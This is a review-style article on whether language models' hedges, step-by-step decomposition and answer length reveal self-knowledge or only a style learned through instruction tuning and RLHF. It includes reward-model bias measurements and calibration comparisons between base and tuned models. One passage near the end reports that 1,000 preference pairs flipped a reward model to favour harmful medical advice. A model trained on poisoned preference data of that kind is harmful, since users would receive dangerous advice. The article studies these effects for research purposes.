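# Instruction tuning and human feedback as confounds in tests of language models' self-knowledge without tools

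## The three signals and the rival explanations for them

A language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Language models make mistakes, and researchers want to know whether a model has usable information about which of its answers are wrong. They have interpreted hedging, breaking a problem into steps, and writing long replies as signs of this self-knowledge. But developers also train models on example replies and on people's preferences, which shapes the same three features. The same wording can therefore reflect either the model's own uncertainty or a style it learned in training.

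In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of tasks that range from trivial to hopeless for a model without tools. One of the hard tasks is to compute (39,006,255,142 × 342,002,902,703) − 702,386,298 exactly. Suppose a model without a calculator writes "I can't be certain of every digit", splits the multiplication into a dozen partial products, adds them up over a page and a half, and gives a wrong 23-digit answer.

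The doubt in this invented reply was apt. When Sun and colleagues ran six models without tools, average accuracy was 69.4% on easy tasks, 54.4% on medium ones and 15.5% on hard ones. But an apt doubt is not enough to show self-knowledge. Anyone who sees an eleven-digit number next to a twelve-digit number can guess that an answer worked out by hand will be wrong, and a model that opens all long arithmetic with an apology would have produced the same sentence.

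### Metacognition, and where the wording comes from

Psychologists would call what the reply might show metacognition. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, describe it as a loop of two processes, monitoring (judging one's own uncertainty or progress) and control (using that judgement to plan, change strategy or spend more effort). They also find that the literature on language models uses the word loosely, sometimes for any revision of a draft. The stricter, two-process sense is the useful one for interpreting hedges. In the product example, the hedge may reflect monitoring, while the steps and the length may reflect control. Calling a calculator would also have been control, had one been available.

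None of this requires consciousness. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses a purely functional test, in which a model counts as monitoring itself to the extent that some internal signal separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Research on animal metacognition takes a similar approach.

A base model has only learned to predict text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides all later training, called post-training, into three methods. Instruction tuning trains the model token by token on example requests and good replies. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains it to write whole replies that people prefer, and Lambert describes this as largely about style. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as maths problems, rewards the model when its answer passes an automatic check.

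Lambert illustrates how much of the visible difference between base and post-trained models is style. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of that model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Both models produced the fact, but post-training changed how much text came with it.

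RLHF deserves a closer look, because its mechanics explain why a hedge is ambiguous. Developers first collect people's choices between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to them. In the standard (Bradley–Terry) form, the reward model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}.$$

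Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. The score depends only on the text of the prompt and the answer, not on what happened inside the language model as it wrote. So the same hedge gets the same score whether it came from real internal uncertainty or from habit.

Many models are also trained to use tools. They learn to write a formatted request, and a program runs it and adds the result to the text that the model continues from. This training can affect the no-tool condition, a test run in which the model must answer without search, calculator, code or any other tool. A model that has practised with a calculator may have learned to treat big numbers as needing one. If it says "I can't be certain" when it has no calculator, that response might be left over from the practice.

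Researchers use the no-tool condition to establish tool necessity, meaning whether a given model fails a given task without a tool. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran each question ten times without tools, with some randomness in the sampling, and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed even once. This rule is strict, but it makes the label specific to the model. On the same 4,000 arithmetic problems, a tool was necessary for about 14% with Qwen3-8B and about 52% with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A hedge on the same problem can therefore be appropriate for one model but not for another.

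### Turning wording into numbers

To test any of this, researchers need to count things, and the counting involves more judgement than one might expect.

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "probably" or "I am not sure". The easy way to measure hedging is to count phrases from a fixed list, called a lexicon. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, counted Classical Chinese expressions of ignorance and humility in 30 to 50 sampled answers per prompt. The other way is to have a person or a second language model read and grade each answer. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, had two raters sort answers into three levels: hedged ("I think", "might"), qualified ("likely", "generally", and also any plain statement) and assertive ("definitely"). The raters' agreement on these levels was at first only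 0.498 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It reached 1.0 after they reread the definitions and scored the answers again. Because "likely" was grouped with plain statements, a lexicon that counts it as a hedge would give a different hedging rate for the same answers.

A lexicon also misclassifies replies like "I'm not sure which team you're referring to" as doubtful answers, because "I'm not sure" is on the list even though the reply is a request for missing information. Sadi and colleagues had to relabel 247 replies that only asked for clarification or refused, most of which their raters had first marked as wrong.

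Decomposition means writing out a problem as sub-questions or steps. The researcher has to choose what to count, and numbered lines, sub-questions and intermediate equations are all reasonable choices. Depending on the choice, the long multiplication above could have four steps or forty.

Length is easy to count, whether in tokens or, as Sadi and colleagues did, in words separated by spaces, but it can also distort the judgement of whether an answer is right. Cacioli had to correct an earlier analysis because an automatic scorer had failed to recognise correct answers inside longer sentences. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because the models differed in how wordy they were. After the correction, an apparently perfect inverse relation between accuracy and the informativeness of confidence mostly disappeared. If the scorer marks long answers wrong for being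 long, length will appear to predict error whatever the model is doing.

### Three routes to the same sentence

Go back to the product. Which causes could have put "I can't be certain" on the page?

According to the **style explanation**, the model learned the hedging phrase as part of a style of writing and produces it in response to surface features of the prompt, such as long numbers, a medical topic or a formal register. The model's internal uncertainty about this particular product does not affect whether it hedges. Internal uncertainty here means uncertainty estimated from the model's probabilities, from its hidden states (the numbers its layers pass along), or from disagreement among repeated answers. If this explanation is right, hedging should vary with topic, phrasing and training data. Among questions that look alike, hedged answers should be wrong no more often than unhedged ones.

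Chen and colleagues found a nearly pure case of hedging as a style. They trained a model of 318 million parameters from scratch on Classical Chinese, with no post-training. In that literature, speakers often open with "this foolish minister does not know" and then answer in confident detail. The model used such phrases more often on familiar kinds of question (8.3%) than on questions outside its training material (3.5%). Its probabilities, however, did separate real historical events from fabricated ones. Perplexity, which is higher the less probable a model finds a text, was 2.39 times as high for the fabricated events. The hedging result rests on seven snapshots of a single training run, and Chen and colleagues call it suggestive. It still makes the style explanation hard to dismiss, and it shows that a model can pick up the style from ordinary text, without human feedback.

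According to the **shared-difficulty explanation**, the wording does track how hard a question looks to any model. Multiplying an 11-digit number by a 12-digit number, for example, looks hard to all of them. This explanation predicts that a model's hedges will correlate with its errors across a broad set of questions, but about as well with a different model's errors. It also predicts that hedges will miss questions that look easy but that the model gets wrong.

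The text of a question is enough to predict fairly well whether a model will answer it correctly. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) gave only the questions to a small text encoder of 22.7 million parameters and trained a classifier on its output to predict which ones Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. The encoder had no access to the Llama model and is presumably too small to store much of the relevant knowledge. Across six datasets, the predictions still reached an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83. (AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random question Llama answered correctly above a random one it got wrong, so 0.5 is guessing.) Part of the reason is that models tend to fail on the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models were both right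 or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions.

According to the **self-knowledge explanation**, the signal depends on the model's own internal state and carries information about how likely the model is to succeed. If this is right, then among questions that are equally hard for comparable models, hedges should still identify the ones this model gets wrong. Changing the model's state while keeping the question the same should also change the wording.

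*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that introspection requires access to oneself that outsiders lack. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found no consistent advantage for models that predict their own correctness over models that predict another's. Finding such an advantage is informative about self-knowledge, but failing to find one is less so. Ashuach and colleagues point out that if two models succeed on mostly the same questions, one can predict the other's correctness well from its own internal state, so a real internal signal in the other will not show up as an advantage.

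The explanations can also be true together. One way to write this down is

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(\text{hedge}) = \alpha + \beta_S\, S(x) + \beta_D\, D(x) + \beta_U\, U_m(x),$$

where $S(x)$ stands for the surface cues in prompt $x$, $D(x)$ for how hard the question looks to any model, and $U_m(x)$ for the internal uncertainty of this model $m$. The constant $\alpha$ is the model's general readiness to hedge. Style corresponds to $\beta_S$, shared difficulty to $\beta_D$ and self-knowledge to $\beta_U$, with the further condition that $U_m$ really does carry information about success. One could put step count or token count on the left-hand side instead.

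This is a familiar statistical confound. Long numbers look hard, are hard, and probably also raise internal uncertainty, so $S$, $D$ and $U_m$ are correlated. A study that records only hedges and errors cannot separate their effects.

### A hedge that only tracks the topic

A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. A model gets 400 of 1,000 medical questions wrong and 100 of 1,000 trivia questions wrong. Post-training has made it sound cautious on medical topics, so it hedges 30% of its medical answers and 5% of its trivia answers. Within each topic, it hedges at random.

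| Topic | Wrong answers | Wrong with a hedge | Right answers | Right with a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 400 | 120 (30%) | 600 | 180 (30%) |
| Trivia | 100 | 5 (5%) | 900 | 45 (5%) |
| Pooled | 500 | 125 (25%) | 1,500 | 225 (15%) |

Someone who sees only the bottom row will conclude that the model hedges more when it is wrong, 25% against 15%. To get the AUROC, draw one wrong answer and one right answer at random. The signal wins if only the wrong one has a hedge and loses if only the right one does, and a tie counts as half. For a yes-or-no signal this works out to

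$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(h_{\text{wrong}} - h_{\text{right}}),$$

where $h$ is the share of answers with a hedge. Pooled, that gives 0.5 + (0.25 − 0.15)/2 = 0.55. Within medicine it is 0.5, and within trivia it is 0.5. The model has no information whatever about which of its answers are wrong, at least none that reaches its hedges. All of the apparent signal comes from a habit that happens to be stronger on the harder topic.

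The effect could as easily have been reversed. If the two hedging rates were swapped, the model would hedge on 10% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones in the pooled data, for an AUROC of 0.45. Its hedging would still not depend on whether an answer is right, but it would appear to hedge more often when it is right.

An AUROC of 0.55 is small, but it is close to the 0.56 that Sadi and colleagues found when they coded the hedges that five real models produced unprompted. Their pooled number therefore cannot be used to tell whether topic alone explains the result. However, when they fitted a statistical model with a separate baseline for each question and each language model, wrong answers still had higher odds of a hedge, which suggests that topic is not the whole explanation.

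The obvious remedy is to compare answers within a topic. Seo and colleagues did the equivalent for their question-only predictor by keeping the test set's topics out of the training set. On one dataset, ParaRel, the AUROC dropped from 0.83 to 0.58, so most of the apparent foresight came from topic cues. On another, Mintaka, removing the two-option questions and separating the topics lowered it only from 0.67 to 0.62. Some unidentified cues remained. A label like "medical" is coarse, and a model could have different habits for drug doses and for anatomy.

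### Sensitivity, threshold and calibration

The discussion so far has treated a hedge as either present or absent. Whether a model hedges depends on both sensitivity, which is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones, and the threshold, which is how readily the model gives the signal. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that simple correlations between confidence and accuracy mix the two, because a general tendency towards high or low confidence affects the correlation. *Measuring metacognitive performance* explains that the AUROC of a graded confidence rating does not have this problem.

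A hedge, however, is either present or absent, unlike a graded rating, so its AUROC depends on how readily the model hedges. Suppose a model's internal uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered at 0 on questions it gets right and at 1 on questions it gets wrong. The AUROC of that uncertainty is 0.76. If the model hedges whenever its uncertainty exceeds 1, it hedges 50% of its wrong answers and 16% of its right ones, and the AUROC of the hedges is 0.67. If the threshold rises to 2, it hedges 16% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones, and the AUROC falls to 0.57, even though the model has the same internal information and is only more reluctant to hedge. Post-training could easily produce this kind of shift, and a researcher who looked only at hedges might report it as a loss of self-knowledge.

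Calibration is a different property again: agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers. A model is well calibrated if, of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are right. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). Sort $n$ answers into $M$ bins by stated confidence, and in each bin $B_m$ compare the average confidence with the share of correct answers:

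$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

A low ECE, where 0 is perfect, should not be read as evidence of self-knowledge, as Cacioli shows with two imaginary models. Model A states 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% of them right. All its answers land in one bin, where confidence and accuracy match, so its ECE is 0. But because its confidence never varies, it can't help a user decide which answers to check (AUROC 0.5). Model B gets 80% right, stating 95% confidence whenever it is right and 60% whenever it is wrong. Its ECE is much worse, at 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16, even though its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly (AUROC 1).

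Training on style can also produce Model A very easily, because the model only has to express one stock level of confidence that happens to match the average score on the test.

### Learned does not mean false

A model could still use a hedge it learned in training to express real uncertainty, just as people learn the word "probably" from others and use it to report real doubt. If the style explanation is right, a hedge is empty because its wording does not depend on internal uncertainty, not because it came from training.

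Training can target that dependence directly. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that fine-tunes a model so that its hedges match the spread of its own answers, without changing that spread. Whether training can create a real link between a model's state and its words is an empirical question. If this method does create one, the resulting hedges are entirely learned and also a sign of self-knowledge in the sense above.

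Even ordinary RLHF could encourage this. The reward model has no access to the language model's internal state, but if the people who chose between answers checked the facts and disliked confident errors, hedges would receive more reward on wrong answers than on right ones. A model could gain that extra reward by using whatever information it has about its own errors. It could also gain some of it by hedging on topics where errors are common, which is easier and would bring back the problem with the medical and trivia questions.

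The origin of "I can't be certain" settles very little for the 23-digit product. A more informative test would be to give the same model many products of the same length, without a calculator, and see whether it includes the sentence for those it gets wrong but not for those it reliably gets right.

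## What reward models pay for: evidence on hedging and length

If reward models generally penalize hedging, RLHF should remove hedges from a model's answers, including informative ones. A short derivation predicts how much hedging RLHF removes, and several groups have measured the penalty.

### From people's choices to new probabilities

Developers usually build a reward model from an instruction-tuned language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number (Puri and Prakash, 2026, *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*). The number at the last token of the answer is its score. For each pair in which people chose answer $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, training lowers the loss $-\log P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)$, where $P$ is the Bradley–Terry probability from the previous section. Over many similar pairs, the difference in score settles at the log odds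 of people's choices. If people pick the plain version of an answer over the hedged version 55 times in 100, the best-fitting difference is log(55/45), or about 0.20.

The next stage trains the language model $\pi$ to earn a high average reward, minus a charge for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

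The second expectation is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of drift. Putting both terms under one expectation gives

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

Up to a constant that makes it sum to 1, the denominator is itself a probability distribution over answers. The whole expression is therefore $-\beta$ times a KL divergence, plus a constant, and it is largest when $\pi$ matches that distribution:

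$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\bigl(r(x,y)/\beta\bigr).$$

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that multiplying every reward by a number $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$. We can therefore tell little about the trained model from a gap between two scores unless we divide the gap by $\beta$.

### A constant penalty on hedging

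Now take two versions of one answer, identical except that one of them has a hedge. Suppose the reward model scores the hedged version lower by $d$. Dividing the formula for one version by the formula for the other gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{hedged})}{\pi^*(\text{plain})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{hedged})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{plain})}\; e^{-d/\beta}.$$

So a constant penalty multiplies the odds of hedging by the same factor on every question. Suppose the starting model hedges 40% of the time when it is unsure and 10% of the time when it is sure, and $d/\beta = 2$. Its odds of hedging when unsure are 0.4/0.6 = 0.67. Multiplying by $e^{-2} = 0.135$ gives 0.09, which is a hedging rate of 8.3%.

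| | Hedges when unsure | Hedges when sure | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 6 |
| After training, $d/\beta = 2$ | 8.3% | 1.5% | 7 points | 6 |

The odds ratio stays at 6 because the same factor multiplies both odds. In this sense the link between doubt and hedging is intact, and only the threshold for hedging has moved. The remaining hedges are even slightly better signs of doubt, since they are now 5.6 times as common when the model is unsure as when it is sure, up from 4 times. But hedges are now so rare that they miss most unsure answers. If the unsure answers are exactly the wrong ones, the AUROC of hedging as a yes-or-no signal drops from 0.65 to 0.53.

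A weak preference against hedges is enough to produce this effect. The 55-to-45 preference above gives $d = 0.20$, so $d/\beta = 2$ when $\beta = 0.1$. Published runs often use a smaller $\beta$ (Lamparth and colleagues set it to 0.02), which makes the ratio larger. However, real training usually stops short of the optimum, and developers often rescale rewards during training.

### When the penalty varies

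Suppose the same penalty applies to trivia but not to medicine. The model still hedges on 40% of the medical questions it is unsure about and 10% of those it is sure about, but for trivia these rates drop to 8.3% and 1.5%. It now hedges more often on medical questions it is sure about than on trivia questions it is unsure about.

Pooling the topics can then hide a real signal. For example, if the model is unsure about 100 of 1,000 medical questions and 900 of 1,000 trivia questions, it hedges 11.5% of its unsure answers and 9.1% of its sure ones overall. Its hedges look almost useless, even though the odds ratio within each topic is still 6. A habit of hedging more on some topics can therefore conceal self-knowledge as well as imitate it, as it did in the previous section's made-up example.

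A penalty could also differ between answers the model is sure of and answers it is unsure of. In that case the odds ratio does change:

$$\text{OR}_{\text{after}} = \text{OR}_{\text{before}} \times e^{(d_{\text{sure}}-d_{\text{unsure}})/\beta}.$$

Suppose a reward model subtracts $2\beta$ for hedging a right answer and nothing for hedging a wrong one. If the language model is unsure on exactly the questions it gets wrong, the odds ratio rises from 6 to about 44, so RLHF would make hedges more informative. Whether this happens in practice depends on how real reward models score hedges on right and wrong answers.

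### How reward models score hedges

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) reported the first clear numbers in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They used a reward model that the OpenAssistant project had built on DeBERTa, a small text encoder, to score replies to questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies with a strengthener ("I'm certain it's") scored 0.82, and replies with a hedge scored −1.86. Since plain replies scored higher than those with a strengthener, the model was not simply rewarding expressed confidence.

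Zhou and colleagues then examined the human choices used to train that reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. In direct comparisons, people chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. They had no preference for strengtheners, which were also slightly more common in rejected texts. Part of the preference against hedges may reflect answer quality, because hedged answers could also have been worse and the counts do not control for that.

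Still, the reward model penalized hedging far more than people did. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a gap of 5.9 points means that people would pick the plain reply about 360 times for every time they picked the hedged one, a far stronger preference than any in the preference data.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test on five reward models. One was the same DeBERTa model. The other four, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and one from the Allen Institute for AI, were recent and near the top of the public rankings. The questions came from four multiple-choice sets covering school maths (GSM8K-MC), academic subjects (MMLU), factual questions with plausible wrong options (PlausibleQA) and a mixture of reasoning tasks (BigBench).

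For each question, Fein and colleagues wrote a plain version of an answer ("The answer is …") and a hedged one ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …"). They argue that a good reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last.

The reward models mostly reversed the bottom of this order. On school maths, the four recent models scored the hedged wrong answer above the plain wrong answer in only 0.7% to 5.6% of pairs. When Fein and colleagues hedged the right answer and left the wrong one plain, the reward models picked the right answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average. The drop was 9.4 points for DeBERTa and between 22.6 and 30.6 for the recent models. DeBERTa was already close to guessing on maths and had little accuracy to lose, so its smaller drop does not make it the better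 judge.

DeBERTa's results also show that the size of the penalty depends heavily on the wording. On these full-sentence pairs, it scored the plain wrong answer higher in 61% to 73% of cases, depending on the question set, which is a real preference but far weaker than 360 to 1.

The penalty varied by subject too, so the trivia-and-medicine example is not far-fetched. The Allen Institute's model scored hedged wrong answers above plain wrong ones in 5.6% of pairs on school maths, 28.3% on MMLU and 62.6% on PlausibleQA. On that last set it favoured the hedge. Training against this reward model would tend to produce a language model that hedges on facts and is blunt about arithmetic, for reasons that need have nothing to do with how well it knows either. (The question sets also differ in format, so subject may not be the only cause.)

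### Taking the penalty out

Fein and colleagues could remove most of the penalty with a simple operation on the reward model's hidden states. They averaged the final-layer state $\mathbf{h}$ over hedged answers, did the same for plain answers, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction $\mathbf{p}$ that stands for hedging. They then deleted the part of each state that lies along it before the model computed its score:

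$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

Afterwards, hedging a right answer changed accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, stayed at 70.1%. The same template had supplied both the direction and the test pairs, so the operation might have removed only a reaction to one stock phrase. To check, Fein and colleagues collected 257 cases on RewardBench 2 where the change had flipped the reward model's choice, and had GPT-5.1 rate how much uncertainty each answer expressed. The newly favoured answers averaged 3.29 out of 10, against 2.40 for the old favourites, so the effect did carry over to ordinary text, though it was modest.

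Before the change, one Skywork model (the 8-billion-parameter version built on Llama) scored a plain right answer above a hedged version of the same answer in 99.7% of MMLU cases where it could identify the right answer, and in 98.6% of cases where it could not. Its preference for the plain version hardly depended on whether it could identify the right answer. After the change, the two figures were 65.4% and 33.7%, so the model now usually scored the plain version higher when it could identify the right answer and the hedged version higher when it could not.

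This looks very much like the distinction between threshold and sensitivity. A large, nearly uniform deduction for hedging had covered up information about correctness that the reward model already had. (The percentages count wins and do not measure margins, so the original penalty could have varied in size even where the plain version nearly always won.)

Reward models also give higher scores to answers with high numerical confidence ratings. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy of each answer and from 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently scored the first copy higher, even when people had rejected the answer.

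### Length, and a change of direction

RLHF can turn a small bias toward length in the preference data into a large one in the reward. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied three preference datasets: WebGPT, with human ratings of answers to open questions; Stack, with upvotes on technical answers; and RLCD, with machine-generated preferences over dialogue. Always guessing that the longer answer had won was right 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between the reward models' scores and length averaged 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively.

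Training on those scores made answers longer, from an average of 100 tokens to 230 on WebGPT. To measure how much of the gain in reward came from length alone, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin. Only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. They then trained without the reward model, rewarding answers only for being close to a target length. An automatic judge preferred the resulting model to the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, almost the same as the 58% for ordinary RLHF.

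Balancing the preference data by length did not reliably remove the correlation between reward and length. It did on WebGPT, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD the correlation barely changed. Singhal and colleagues traced the problem to the pairs that reward models learned most confidently, which were largely those where the longer answer was preferred.

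Recent reward models can favour shorter answers, so a long answer from a tuned model is not necessarily a result of the reward. Fein and colleagues paired wrong solutions to maths problems, about 184 words long, with right ones that were either concise (171 words on average) or padded to about 477 words. The table shows the share of pairs in which each reward model scored the right solution higher.

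| Reward model | Right solution concise | Right solution padded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa did not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions when their lengths were similar, and it favored padded ones. Padding the correct solution reduced the accuracy of the four newer models, by 25 points for the Allen Institute's model. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the earlier bias toward long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. Whether padding raises or lowers a score therefore depends on the generation of reward model, and a researcher who interprets length as a sign of effort would need to know which kind was used to train the language model being tested.

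On the ordinary answers in RewardBench 2, however, all five models still tended to give longer answers higher scores, with rank correlations of 0.61 for DeBERTa and 0.27 to 0.47 for the others. Those longer answers may in fact be better. The newer models penalise padding in maths solutions, not length in general.

There is also little reason to expect the current direction to last. Puri and Prakash took one of the same Skywork models, whose developers had used 26 million preference pairs, and trained it further on 1,000 pairs that favoured harmful medical advice. Before this training, the model never scored the harmful answer higher on their test pairs, but afterwards it did so in 87.6% of them, across eight fields of advice. If 1,000 pairs can reverse a preference about harm, a modest change in the data could probably reverse one about hedges or length.

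### From the incentive to the trained model

A reward model's scores on prepared pairs measure an incentive, but what a language model learns from that incentive also depends on the starting model, the training algorithm and how answers are sampled. Fein and colleagues say that they did not examine what language models learn from it.

Leng and colleagues found that the effect of reward-model training on calibration depended on whether the training prompts asked for confidence ratings. They trained Llama-3-8B twice against the same ordinary reward model, then asked it for direct answers with a confidence rating. Expected calibration error improved on four of six datasets when the training prompts never asked for a rating. When a quarter of the single-turn training prompts did ask for one, calibration error got worse on five of the six, and the AUROC of the ratings fell on all six, to between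 0.50 and 0.52. This is probably because a reward for high ratings has little effect if the model writes no ratings during training. The same should hold for hedges that a starting model hardly ever produces.

They also changed the incentive by retraining the reward model to score high confidence ratings above low ones on good answers and below them on bad answers. A penalty of this kind should raise the odds ratio. Calibration error was lower than after ordinary RLHF on all six datasets, but AUROC rose on three and fell on three. The ratings had moved closer to the model's average accuracy without becoming a reliably better guide to which answers were wrong.

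Lamparth and colleagues found an even wider gap between incentive and result. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with four random seeds, using the Llama-based Skywork reward model, which had scored plain wrong answers above hedged ones in at least 90% of pairs on every question set. The model's stated confidence, the AUROC of that confidence, and its accuracy on trivia questions did not change. That may be because the model had already been post-trained, or because rating confidence and hedging are different behaviours.

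When they added a length penalty, though, stated confidence did change. At the strongest setting, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, average confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on the trivia questions dropped from 0.56 to 0.41. That run had no direct penalty for expressing doubt, but Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedges take up tokens.

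## Comparing the same model before and after tuning

Researchers can measure the effect of post-training by comparing a base model with its tuned version. Several developers release both, and the two share the same architecture and pretraining. If they behave differently under the same prompt, post-training is the reason. Comparing tuned models from different companies doesn't isolate this effect, because those models also differ in size, data and knowledge.

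The difference still needs interpreting. Let $u$ be the model's internal confidence in an answer and $c$ the confidence it states:

$$c = f(u) + e.$$

The function $f$ describes how the model converts its internal confidence $u$ into a stated number, and $e$ is everything else that affects that number, such as the tone of the prompt. Post-training can change $f$, for example by adding 20 points to every stated number, which leaves the ranking of answers intact. It can increase $e$, which weakens the link between internal and stated confidence. It can also change $u$, making the model's probabilities a better or worse guide to its errors. To distinguish these changes, researchers have to measure stated confidence, internal confidence and correctness in both versions of the model.

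Most of the studies below ask the model, which has no tools, for a confidence score. A score is easy to compare with a probability, but it is different from a hedge the model writes unprompted.

### Training and the chat format

The early work was about calibration. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), Kadavath and colleagues (2022), OpenAI's GPT-4 report and Tian and colleagues (2023) all indicated that base models' probabilities were well calibrated and that post-training made their calibration worse. Tian and colleagues also found that in tuned models, confidence stated in words was better calibrated than the probabilities.

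*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats the general rule that tuning harms calibration, but there are exceptions. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares eight pairs of untuned and tuned models on sorting user requests by purpose. The tuned version had the higher expected calibration error (ECE) in five pairs and the lower one in three. For Qwen2.5-7B, ECE fell from 0.173 before tuning to 0.066 after.

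The early comparisons also confounded training with prompt format, because researchers gave the base model plain text to continue and the tuned model a conversation between a user and an assistant. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two by also running the tuned models on the base models' plain prompt. Across six pairs from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, most of the increase in ECE on MMLU came from the training. Average ECE was 0.062 for the base models, 0.193 for the tuned models with the plain prompt and 0.220 for the tuned models with the chat format.

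The chat format also affected how confident the tuned model was in an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each of a question's four options in turn either in the assistant's reply or in the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was that the answer was correct. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's reply, by 18 percentage points on average for stated percentages and by 27 points for verbal labels from "very low" to "very high". Because the researchers had inserted the answers themselves, the extra confidence came from the answer's place in the conversation, not from the model having chosen it.

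In a second attempt to separate the effects of training and format, format accounted for more of the overconfidence. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, counted confident errors on 22,267 factual questions, defining these as wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. Llama-3-8B made 18 as a base model, 108 after tuning with a bare prompt, and 637 after tuning with the chat format. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the model's weights, but on these counts about 85% of it appears only with the chat format. The exact counts are not very reliable, because the paper's tables give three different totals (23, 38 and 63) for a related base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same questions. Still, both studies found that some of the overconfidence remains without the chat format.

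### Stated confidence against the model's own probabilities

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the largest comparison of stated and internal confidence. They ran 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on eight multiple-choice tasks and two free-answer tasks. On the multiple-choice tasks, each model gave an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10, and they measured internal confidence as the probability of the chosen option.

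| Measure | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between average stated and average internal confidence | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Mean correlation across individual questions | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between the two kinds of confidence | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

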